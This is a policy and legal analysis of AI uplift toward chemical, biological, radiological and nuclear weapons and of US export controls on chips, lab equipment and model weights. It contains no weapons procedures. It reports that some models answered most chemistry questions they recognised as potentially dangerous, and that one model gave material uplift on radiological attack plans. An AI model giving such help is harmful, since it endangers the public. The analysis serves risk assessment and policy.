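The study by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, is unusual in comparing all four kinds of weapon. It used an unnamed model that had not yet been released. The 527 non-specialist participants wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios, and nobody carried out any part of a plan. Participants needed at least one relevant college-level course for the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, but none for the nuclear one.

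Some participants planned with the model from the start, and others had only public tools. Another group planned without the model, then used it to revise their plans on a different day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the grading scale's range, and appeared both when people used the model to write a plan and when they used it to revise one.

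| Weapon type | Model-assisted work with instruction rated expert-level | Experts' estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The ratings for expert-level instruction are a poor guide to uplift. The chemical and radiological ratings were almost the same, but only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. The state laws' test of "expert-level assistance" may be a poor guide for the same reason.

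The main evidence on radiological weapons is this test, which Amazon ran on its own model. Amazon responded by changing the model's training and content filter, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again. The original result still matters for models whose developers have not taken similar steps, or whose users can undo them.

In the nuclear task, participants had a $75,000 budget and planned only how to acquire nuclear material and smuggle it across a border. They did not design a bomb, so the result does not show whether a model could help with that. For a non-expert, though, obtaining the material would probably be harder than designing the weapon, and a model cannot supply plutonium or enriched uranium.

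For chemical weapons, the Amazon study found that people improved the operational parts of a plan when they used the model to revise it, but not the technical parts, and the improvement did not meet the full test. The other evidence comes mostly from written tests. AISI's expert baseline is 48% for chemistry questions and 38% for biology, and AISI says models' chemistry is fast catching up with their biology. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a newer set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Roughly 30 models generally scored about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. But nobody has shown that a novice with those answers would do better in a chemistry laboratory.

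### Novice uplift and expert uplift

Novice uplift usually means helping an untrained person do something specialists can already do, such as make a known weapon. Expert uplift means helping a specialist work faster or more reliably, or do something no one has done before. The evidence for each can differ, because an expert knows what to ask and is more likely to spot a wrong answer.

In a 2024 study by OpenAI, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, doctoral-level biologists scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, but even their best plans were not fully workable.

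People who worry most about experts argue that experts are already closer to being able to build a weapon, so a model that is no use to an amateur could still help a specialist past the last obstacle. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, and an expert's from 10% to 15%. The novice's chance doubles and the expert's grows by only half, but the expert's increase is 500 times as large in percentage points. The case for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. Which group adds more to the total risk depends on how many people in each would attempt an attack, and none of these studies measures that.

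### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out such help. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic did so partly because, in its own trials, Claude models gave novices notable help towards acquiring biological weapons.

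Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, distinguish two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model that has not crossed CB-2 could still help a novice do great harm with a known weapon.

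All of these are self-assessments. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what result would be worrying, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Outsiders may struggle to check the conclusion, since Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's report met a full set of standards for reporting chemical and biological tests.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more consistent way to decide, which is to compare a model with an appropriate base case, separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk, and leave a margin of safety for uncertainty. The Amazon method is more exact because it fixes the size of improvement that counts, 10%, before anyone sees the results, though that figure is still a judgement about how much help is too much.

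Whether a model is judged dangerous can depend on what its developer has to show. If the developer must show a statistically significant improvement in novices' performance before calling a model dangerous, the models in the Active Site trial would not be judged dangerous on the trial's main measure. But if the developer must be confident that a model does not double a novice's chance of success, it could not clear the same models, because the data are compatible with an effect of that size.

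## What do US export rules on weapons programmes already forbid?

Anyone who exports an item knowing that it will be used for a biological weapon needs a licence from BIS, whether the item is a fermenter, a program or a page of instructions. The requirement applies however little the item would help, so BIS can enforce it without settling the debate about uplift. But it depends on what the exporter knows, and a chatbot company usually knows very little about the person asking the questions.

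### The catch-all rules

The EAR's catch-all controls on weapons, which apply to unlisted items as well as listed ones, are in Part 744.

Section 744.2, set out in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, covers research on nuclear explosive devices as well as making and testing them. It also covers some civilian activity, such as building a reactor outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Separating isotopes, which is how a country enriches uranium, is covered even where inspectors have access. Exports to certain countries are exempt.

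Section 744.3 covers rockets and drones, and its heading in CustomsMobile's *Control Policy* includes ballistic missiles, space launchers and target drones. It matters here mainly because it also applies to rockets and drones of any range that someone intends to use to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Section 744.4 bans exports for chemical and biological weapons. According to BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, the ban covers every stage from design to stockpiling and repair, "in or by any country or destination, worldwide". The exceptions that let companies ship many listed goods without a licence do not apply. The amount of help matters only when someone applies for a licence, which BIS refuses if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon.

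These rules do not clearly cover radiological weapons. A dirty bomb spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it is not a nuclear explosive device, and neither the nuclear section nor the chemical and biological section names it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of the radioactive material, but this licensing does not cover advice or ordinary equipment. This gap may matter because radiological plans were the only kind for which the Amazon study found material uplift.

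### What counts as knowing

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. The definition that BIS (2004) quoted covers certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. A footnote in BIS's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* confirms that "know" includes having reason to know. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog explains that the high-probability test, part of the EAR since 1996, is aimed at wilful blindness. An exporter cannot escape the rule by deliberately not asking where the goods are going. If the buyer's behaviour raises suspicions, BIS's guidance is that the exporter should resolve them before shipping.

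In July 2025, for example, BIS acted against Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design software. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias for a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and the combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

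That case concerned one customer with a traceable identity. A chatbot company with millions of users may be almost certain that a few of them want to hurt people, but this does not seem to count as knowledge under the EAR, because any particular user is very unlikely to be building a weapon. The company's position changes once it has evidence about a particular account.

BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that particular exports will end up in a weapons programme, without having to prove what the company knew. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give such a notice to an individual company. BIS must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. A company that receives no notice must still obey the general rule.

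### What US persons may not support

The catch-all rules on exports apply only to items subject to the EAR, while section 744.6 restricts the activities of US persons. The Export Control Reform Act directs the president to control US persons' activities connected with weapons of mass destruction, and BIS revised the EAR to do so in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). "US person" here includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies with their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

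The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids a US person to "support" chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. It also forbids support for nuclear explosive devices and missiles in certain countries. (The section restricts support for some countries' military intelligence too, and the Commerce Department used the EAR's military-intelligence controls in June 2026 for its order on two Anthropic models.)

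Support includes shipping foreign-made goods from one foreign country to another, helping someone else do so, and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the weapons work. The word "may" makes this last category broader than the catch-all rule on exports, under which the exporter must know that the item will go into a weapon. An American engineer who goes abroad to repair a German-made centrifuge for a biological weapons laboratory has provided support, even though she has exported nothing.

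### CSET's argument that the rules already cover AI

CSET argues that these rules already make it difficult to use an American model to help another party build a weapon. In its example, a foreign company plans to send a US-origin model to another organisation overseas. If BIS believes the recipient might use the model to develop a missile, it can tell the company that the transfer needs a licence, even if the model is not on a control list. BIS would probably then refuse the licence.

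They put more weight on section 744.6, because it applies even when the underlying software is foreign, open-source or widely available. The regulation supports this reading. It exempts published information from its restrictions on work on Chinese chip factories, but that exemption expressly does not limit the ban on supporting weapons. So an American who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to solve production problems for a foreign nerve-agent programme would break the rule, even though no American technology has been exported.

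CSET also argues that section 744.6 avoids the First Amendment problem of "prior restraint", in which the government stops people from publishing something, because the section controls what people do, not the information they release. This argument is more convincing for repairing a centrifuge than for an activity that consists entirely of explaining something. A court might well treat the explanation as speech, even if it upheld the restriction.

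The argument is strongest for people who knowingly help a weapons programme. CSET acknowledges that the rules do not cover someone who develops AI without knowing, or being told by BIS, that the work could support a weapon. They also do not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction. The rules therefore leave out most AI developers and many of the non-experts who might misuse a model.

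### The May 2025 policy on chips and cloud computing

BIS has applied the catch-all rules to AI mainly through computing power. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would stop enforcing the rule that listed model weights, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on the training of AI models. It warned that a licence requirement may arise when someone knows that a model will serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. The policy applies to training for parties with headquarters in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo, and it describes three situations:

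- A company exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the recipient will use them for this training.
- A cloud provider or other company abroad already has the chips, and someone transfers them in-country for this training. A change of use counts as a transfer.
- A US person provides support or services, knowing that they may assist this training.

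Violators risk civil or criminal penalties. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models even if the company had broken no rule.

The statement leaves some doubt about what a company has to know. Its general condition is that the company knows the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, but its examples mention only knowing whom the training is for. *Trade Compliance Flash*, from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, interprets the statement as putting cloud providers on notice that customers from China and other embargoed countries may be training such models, which may let BIS treat a provider as having known. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, also interprets it as preparation for stricter enforcement.

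The warning signs are in a companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It lists 11 red flags, some of which the list below combines:

- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when BIS first restricted them, or bought far more afterwards.
- The customer gives only a home address for more chips than one person would use, or the end user's address is something like a virtual office.
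- The company has almost no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
- Nobody will say where the chips will end up or where the customer has its headquarters.
- The named recipient, such as a freight forwarder, would not normally need many chips.
- The customer shares an address with a party on a US restricted list, or has one very like it.
- The buyer's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
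- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space to run the chips.
- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users do not have headquarters in China.

BIS also advises suppliers to look harder at data centres of 10 megawatts or more, and recommends site visits or independent audits.

All this may help expose a front company buying chips for a foreign military laboratory, but like other chip controls, it does little about non-experts.

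The November 2026 rule on data centres that rent out computing power goes further than the policy statement. Its new section 744.24, which took effect on 19 November, does not require BIS to show that anyone intends to build a weapon (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### Controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment

For biological weapons, BIS relies on lists as well as the catch-all rules. It takes much of the lists' content from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that agree on which chemical and biological items to control. ECCN 1C351 covers pathogens and toxins, and ECCN 1C353 covers certain genetic material and genetically modified organisms. Other entries cover technology for producing listed pathogens. Exporting a listed pathogen requires a licence, even if it is going to Canada or to a vaccine laboratory.

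ECCN 2B352 covers equipment, including some fermenters. BIS's rule *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (Federal Register, 2023) amended this entry and the one for genetic material. One change clarified that the controls cover isolators, a type of sealed laboratory cabinet, whatever their intended use, except for certain medical isolators. Both entries remain in force.

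The same equipment entry covers automated nucleic acid synthesisers, machines that build DNA or RNA from a digital sequence, if they can make long enough strands with few enough errors. In October 2021, again following an Australia Group decision, BIS added a software entry, ECCN 2D352, in *Commerce Control List* (2021). It covers software that is made for these synthesisers and can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data, and it is also still in force. It does not cover a general chatbot just because the chatbot can discuss DNA. A novice would also be more likely to order DNA from a company than to buy a synthesiser, so for this risk it matters more whether that company screens its orders.

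In January 2025, in the same week as its rule on model weights, BIS restricted two types of laboratory instrument partly because of AI. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) created ECCN 3A069, which covers some mass spectrometers for studying whole proteins and certain flow cytometers, which measure several features of individual cells at once. The entry covers cytometers that are specially designed for spectral analysis or have at least 26 detectors or channels. A companion entry, ECCN 3E069, covers the technology for developing or making these instruments.

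BIS was concerned that the instruments produce large, high-quality biological datasets, which a hostile country could use to train AI for military purposes, including "possibly biological weapons". BIS also warned that combining biotechnology with AI could "lower barriers" to novel weapons. The 2023 executive order has similar wording, but BIS was writing about countries of concern and new weapons, and the people who would use such data are specialists.

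The rule requires a licence for exports to all but a group of mostly allied countries, with a presumption of refusal for destinations including China and Russia. It exempts authorised medical devices. BIS expected about 1,170 more licences a year.

The rule took effect immediately as an interim final rule. The White House budget office cleared a final version on 11 December 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025). The interim version still appears to be in force, since Miller & Chevalier's review of BIS's work up to the end of June 2026 describes the January 2025 controls without mentioning a final rule. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed separate restrictions on American investment in foreign biotechnology. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026)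 lists certain flow cytometers, mass spectrometers and automated laboratories among the technologies covered.

### A novice abroad

Suppose a man in another country, with no training in biology, opens an account with an American chatbot under a false name. Over several weeks, he asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The chatbot runs on servers in Virginia and answers some of his questions.

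The only possible exporter is the company, but it may not have exported anything. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts BIS's long-standing position that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download the software and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrows that position for data centres, but not for an individual asking questions. The model has therefore stayed in Virginia, and only its answers have left the country. An answer may itself be controlled technology, though much of what a chatbot tells a beginner is already public.

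Section 744.6 avoids this difficulty because it applies even without an export. The company is a US person providing a service. If it knows that the service may help with a biological weapon, it must stop or obtain a licence, which BIS would refuse if the help was material.

It is harder to say whether anyone at the company knows what the man is doing. Probably no employee has read the conversation, and he may have described his work as a student project. The model has processed every word, but the EAR's standard concerns what a person knows, and a model is not a person. If an automated filter flagged the account and an employee read the messages, saw what the man was trying to do and left the account open, the company would be in serious legal trouble. It might also be in trouble if it had switched off its filters to avoid finding out, because the definition of knowledge covers wilful avoidance.

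A notice from BIS would help only if officials already knew about the account. If they did, closing it would be simpler than asking the company to apply for a licence. If the man had downloaded an open-weight model instead, there would be no account to close or service to withdraw.

### The same novice in Ohio

If the man were an American citizen in Ohio, asking the same questions and getting the same answers, nothing would go abroad and no foreign person would receive anything. According to CSET, neither the EAR nor the ITAR covers activities of this kind.

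CSET lists wholly domestic activity as outside section 744.6, although the section's phrase "any country or destination worldwide" might seem to include the United States. That limit seems to conflict with CSET's statement that the section would prohibit an American from using an AI model to develop a biological weapon anywhere in the world. The definition of support is also a poor fit for a man working alone, because he is not performing a contract, service or employment for anybody else.

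The result could be different if the man were in Ohio on a student visa, because releasing controlled technology to him could then be a deemed export to his home country. His nationality could matter because export controls exist to keep things from foreign countries and foreign people.

The relevant law for the American in Ohio is criminal law. Section 175 of the federal criminal code forbids anyone to develop, produce or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, and section 229 does much the same for chemical weapons. Both cover attempts. Section 2332h covers weapons that release dangerous radiation, including the dirty bombs that the catch-all rules do not name. Separate rules require people to register before they possess the most dangerous pathogens. All these laws apply even if nothing crosses a border, and a BIS licence would be no defence, because under section 744.6 a licence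 does not authorise a crime.

Prosecutors can use these statutes against the man, but the statutes do not require a chatbot company to look for people like him. Another provision, section 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the learner intends to use it that way. A company that does not know what its user is planning would therefore not be guilty.

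## Why did the United States list model weights for control, and why did it stop?

The catch-all rules depend on what an exporter knows about the buyer. In January 2025 BIS tried a different kind of control by adding the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models to the Commerce Control List, as ECCN 4E091. The entry was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which was mostly about chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It deleted the entry in November 2026.

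### The reason BIS gave

The BIS press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes AI as "giving everyday people increased access to tools that previously required specialized skills". BIS expected malicious actors to exploit this access, and its first example was developing chemical or biological weapons.

The rule's preamble, in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is more explicit about non-experts. BIS cited a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which might supply protocols and troubleshooting advice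 that let non-experts design and produce a weapon cheaply. BIS also cited a Department of Homeland Security finding that AI could lower the barriers for states and non-state actors.

Later evidence only partly supports these predictions, since models have helped novices much more in written tests than in the laboratory.

The regulation also leaves out the non-experts mentioned in its preamble. BIS imposed the licence requirement under the EAR's heading for "regional stability", and whether a developer could send the weights depended mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the rule would help keep the technology from "our foreign adversaries". That aim explains why a rule about chips also covered weights. Denying a country the chips to train a leading model achieves little if one of its companies can obtain a copy of the trained model's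 weights.

### How the entry worked

The entry applied only to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, the same figure as the general reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total. BIS believed that no existing model reached the threshold, but expected the most advanced models to reach it soon.

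The entry did not cover published weights. It also did not cover a closed model built from published weights if the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. A bank could therefore download a large open-weight model, adapt it to its own records and keep the result private without acquiring a controlled item.

Some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations were also exempt. BIS's press release described these as models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), defined the exemption by training computation. It covered any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. Developers who were unsure could ask BIS to classify their model.

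A company needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer the weights of models that remained on the list anywhere in the world. By default, BIS would refuse the licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside a group of 19 places: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India and Israel were not in the group.

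Under a licence exception, companies based in the 19 places could receive listed weights without a licence, even at a site in another country, unless that site was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS also waived the deemed-export requirement for these companies' permanent regular employees, so a Californian developer could let an Indian engineer on its staff work with the weights.

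To use the exception, a company had to store the weights securely. The main conditions were:

- An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met a strict US federal standard for cloud security.
- The operator had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data.
- For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, the operator had to work out how much data legitimate use required and cap the output at that rate.
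- If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as an API for putting questions to the model.
- The operator had to vet staff and run a programme against insider threats.

BIS even ruled out windows in the core server areas. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions.

BIS also wanted to control weights that foreign companies produced abroad. It used a "foreign direct product rule", which extends the EAR to some items made abroad with American technology. BIS treated a data centre as a kind of factory and the weights as its product. If the data centre ran on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, any listed weights it produced were too, as were fine-tuned or compressed versions of them. For example, an Emirati company that trained a large closed model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips would have needed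 American permission to give a copy to an Egyptian company.

BIS added a red flag to its guidance to warn cloud companies that rented computing power to a company based outside the 19 places for training a listed model. If the customer then exported the weights without a required licence, the cloud company might have aided and abetted the violation.

### Three invented models

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and a developer would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations to match the best published model.

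A company in San Francisco trains Alder, a general-purpose chatbot, with 3 × 10^26 operations and keeps the weights private. Alder exceeds both the fixed threshold and the level set by the best published model, so its weights are on the list. The company can put a copy of the weights in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence if the site meets the security conditions. If a bank in Warsaw wants a copy for its own servers, the company must apply for a licence and should expect a refusal. But the bank can use Alder through an API without any licence under this entry, because the weights stay where they are.

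Birch is a closed model from a small company in Boston, trained on protein and gene sequences with 2 × 10^24 operations. That is a fiftieth of the fixed threshold of 10^26, so the company can send the weights to the Warsaw bank, or almost anyone else, unless a catch-all control applies. Yet Birch resembles BIS's example of a model that might help non-experts make weapons. Its training compute is also 20 times the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models (10^23), but BIS did not include that threshold in the entry.

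A French company trains Cedar with 6 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights online. Cedar is the most capable of the three models, but the entry does not cover it because its weights are published. Its release can also take Alder off the list. If a developer would now need 5 × 10^26 operations to match the best published model, Alder's 3 × 10^26 is no longer enough to keep it there. Under the regulation, the best published model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have ended American controls on American weights by publishing a better model.

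The exemption would have worked less well if Cedar's developer had found a way to train with much less computation. Suppose others could match Cedar with only 5 × 10^25 operations. A literal reading of the regulation would then have kept Alder under control because Alder used more than that, even though anyone could download a model just as good. The description in BIS's press release would have exempted Alder. Computation was easier to measure than capability, but the two measures can lead to opposite decisions about whether to control a model.

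None of this would have affected a non-expert who used Alder through an ordinary account. In its conditions for approved data centres abroad, BIS said it was not prohibiting API access to models, and would prohibit it only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

The entry might still have reduced the risk from non-experts indirectly, by making theft harder. If someone stole the weights of a capable closed model and posted them online, amateurs could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The storage conditions addressed such theft, which is probably the best argument that the entry helped guard against non-experts. However, those conditions applied to copies held under the exception or in approved data centres, and a developer that kept its only copy in the United States did not have to meet them.

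### Why BIS left out open weights

The EAR already exempted published material. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. Published items are not subject to the EAR, so the catch-all controls on exports do not apply to them, though Americans still may not use them to support a foreign weapons programme.

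The exemption depends on whether material is publicly available, and generally not on how dangerous it is. It was extended to model weights, with the odd result that Alder's developer would have needed a licence to give one copy to a Polish bank, but not to publish the file for the whole world. BIS evidently intended this, since it wrote into its data-centre conditions that nothing in them should prevent the "intentional publication" of weights.

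A model that people call open may not qualify as published. According to Mondaq's account, that depends on the terms of its licence. A developer that lets people download the weights but forbids them to pass the file on has restricted its further dissemination, so the file may not count.

BIS could have tried to change the exemption for published items, because BIS administers the regulation and the exemption already has exceptions. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR. So do certain files for making guns, if someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

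BIS exempted open weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. The most advanced open models were then less capable than the best closed ones, so BIS could argue that closed models posed the worst risks. But that argument gets weaker as open models improve, and the regulation made no provision for this. A model good enough to help an amateur make a weapon could have been published and still been exempt. Controlling open weights also faced a practical obstacle, because nobody can recall a published file, and a possible legal one, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech.

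### What the courts decided about publishing code

Opponents of controls on open weights often cite three lawsuits over export controls on computer files, but none produced a final appeals-court ruling that the government may not restrict the publication of code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him 2–1 in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority held that his source code was speech, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. It said explicitly that it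 was not holding all software to be expressive.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that decision later in 1999 to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The panel's reasoning is still worth reading, but it does not bind any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government had allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing such code, but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley*, in 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court to consider the newly relaxed regulations, without striking down the export rules. It indicated that the government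 could restrict code because of what the code does if the restriction met an intermediate constitutional test. Under that test, the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it.

*Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* is closer to the debate about weapons. A Texas company had posted files for making guns, including a 3D-printable plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down while officials decided whether the ITAR covered them. The company sued and asked for an order letting it publish while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one, reasoning that the possible harm to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company's rights. The majority expressly avoided deciding whether the restriction violated the First Amendment, but the dissenting judge thought it probably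 did.

The government settled that case in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. Several states then sued to stop the files from circulating, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change on administrative procedure grounds rather than free speech grounds. In 2020 the government moved most of these files from the ITAR to the EAR, which is how they became an exception to the rule on published material.

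Model weights are harder to classify than any of these files. A programmer can read source code and learn an idea from it, which was central to both the Bernstein and Junger decisions. Nobody can read billions of numbers that way, so weights resemble object code or the gun files, which are useful mainly because a machine can act on them. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others study them to learn how models work. A court could reasonably see that as scientific communication.

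If a court treated the release of weights as speech, the test in *Junger* would require the government to present evidence that the danger of a model helping amateurs was real, not just possible, and that an American restriction would reduce it. The second point could be difficult to prove if foreign developers were publishing models of similar capability.

These cases gave BIS little reason to think it could safely require a licence to publish weights, but they did not rule this out. BIS avoided the question by exempting published weights.

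### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations, recorded 67 public comments on the rule.

Most of the public argument was about chips. The rule limited the number of advanced chips that companies could export to most of the world, and Nvidia, the leading seller, called it "misguided" on the day it came out. Microsoft objected to how it treated friendly countries outside the favoured group, and commentators at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposed the rule. But Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that some AI companies publicly supported it, and Anthropic was one of them.

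On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule because it said the rule burdened industry, damaged relations with countries relegated to "second-tier" status, and would have "stifled American innovation", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, in a statement quoted in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

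The diplomatic complaint had some merit for weights as well as chips. Germany was in the favoured group and Poland was not, although both belong to the EU and NATO. It is hard to see how that distinction would have kept amateurs from obtaining a model. The complaint about burdens applied less to weights because, according to BIS, the entry covered no existing model when it was published.

None of the three reasons addresses the claim that AI could help non-experts make weapons. BIS did not withdraw that claim or argue that the evidence had changed. On the same day, it published its policy statement warning companies not to help train models for foreign weapons programmes, so it still saw some connection between AI and these weapons. But that warning concerned parties based in China and other embargoed countries and did not cover the risk from non-experts.

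ECCN 4E091 remained on the Commerce Control List for 18 months after the press release of May 2025, but BIS declined to enforce it. This was awkward for exporters, because a promise not to enforce a rule is easier to reverse than a repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO in November 2025 to determine whether the press release itself was a "rule", which agencies must submit to Congress under the Congressional Review Act.

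BIS took until November 2026 to complete the repeal. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it planned to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined one. On 26 February 2026 the White House budget office received a final rule from BIS titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The repeal came in a separate interim final rule, which mainly covers foreign data centres that rent out computing power.

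In the summary of that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS explains the repeal only by noting that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that the changes formalise the rescission announced in May 2025. These are reasons to tidy up the regulations, but they do not show that weights need no control. BIS's public announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither model weights nor the repeal.

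The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed ECCN 4E091, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the licence exception for companies based in the favoured countries. It also ended the programme for approving data centres abroad, which included many of the security conditions. It kept some chip provisions, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

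As a result, no entry on the EAR's control list now names model weights. Alder's developer could send the file to the bank in Warsaw without a licence, provided it had no reason to know of a prohibited use and BIS had not told it that it needed one. As with any unlisted item, the developer would still need to check the catch-all controls, sanctions and restrictions on particular recipients.

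## Is a model's answer an export of weapons data?

If a chatbot in Virginia gives a user in another country unpublished instructions for making a nerve agent, the ITAR probably treat those instructions as "technical data", and the company that runs the chatbot may have exported them without a licence. A civil penalty under the ITAR does not depend on what the company knew about the user, unlike the EAR's catch-all rules. No court seems to have decided whether these rules apply to a model's answers, and there are good arguments that they do not.

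### What counts as technical data

Technical data is mainly information "required for" making or using a defence article. The definition in the eCFR excludes basic descriptions of what a weapon is and does, so an explanation of how nerve agents affect the body is not technical data, but an unpublished procedure for producing a nerve agent would be.

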